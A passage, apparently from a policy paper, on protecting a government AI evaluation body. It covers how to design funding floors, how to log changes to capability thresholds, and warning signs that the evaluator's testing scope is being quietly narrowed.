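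A funding floor on the total budget wouldn't have helped the CDC's gun researchers, because Congress kept the total and moved their money elsewhere. A floor set as a percentage shrinks with the budget. If the budget falls from $10 million to $6 million, a 15% floor falls from $1.5 million to $900,000. A minimum dollar amount for each subject, adjusted for inflation, would be harder to evade. Officials could still spend it on contractors who produce nothing useful, or spend it late. Congress can override any floor in the next spending law, though it would have to do so in public.

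None of these safeguards would stop an official from raising a secret threshold. To prevent that, the law would need to require the evaluator to record the date and reason for each change, and to report how recent models compare with both the old and new thresholds. If a model crosses only the old threshold, the committees should hear about it.

### Signs that the scope is shrinking

Any one of these signs can have an innocent cause, but several in the same subject area justify a hearing or a request to the inspector general.

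- A subject that appeared in earlier reports is missing from the latest one, without a reason.
- Developers release more models, but the evaluator tests fewer of them in a given subject.
- The only specialist in a subject leaves, and the post stays vacant for six months.
- Testing time or the number of attempts per model falls.
- The evaluator keeps using benchmarks that nearly every model passes. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all five models listed scored at least 95% on all three mathematics tests, which therefore say little about which is stronger.
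- A threshold or its definition changes shortly before a major national company launches a model.
- Proposed tests wait for approval from political appointees, and nobody records the refusals.
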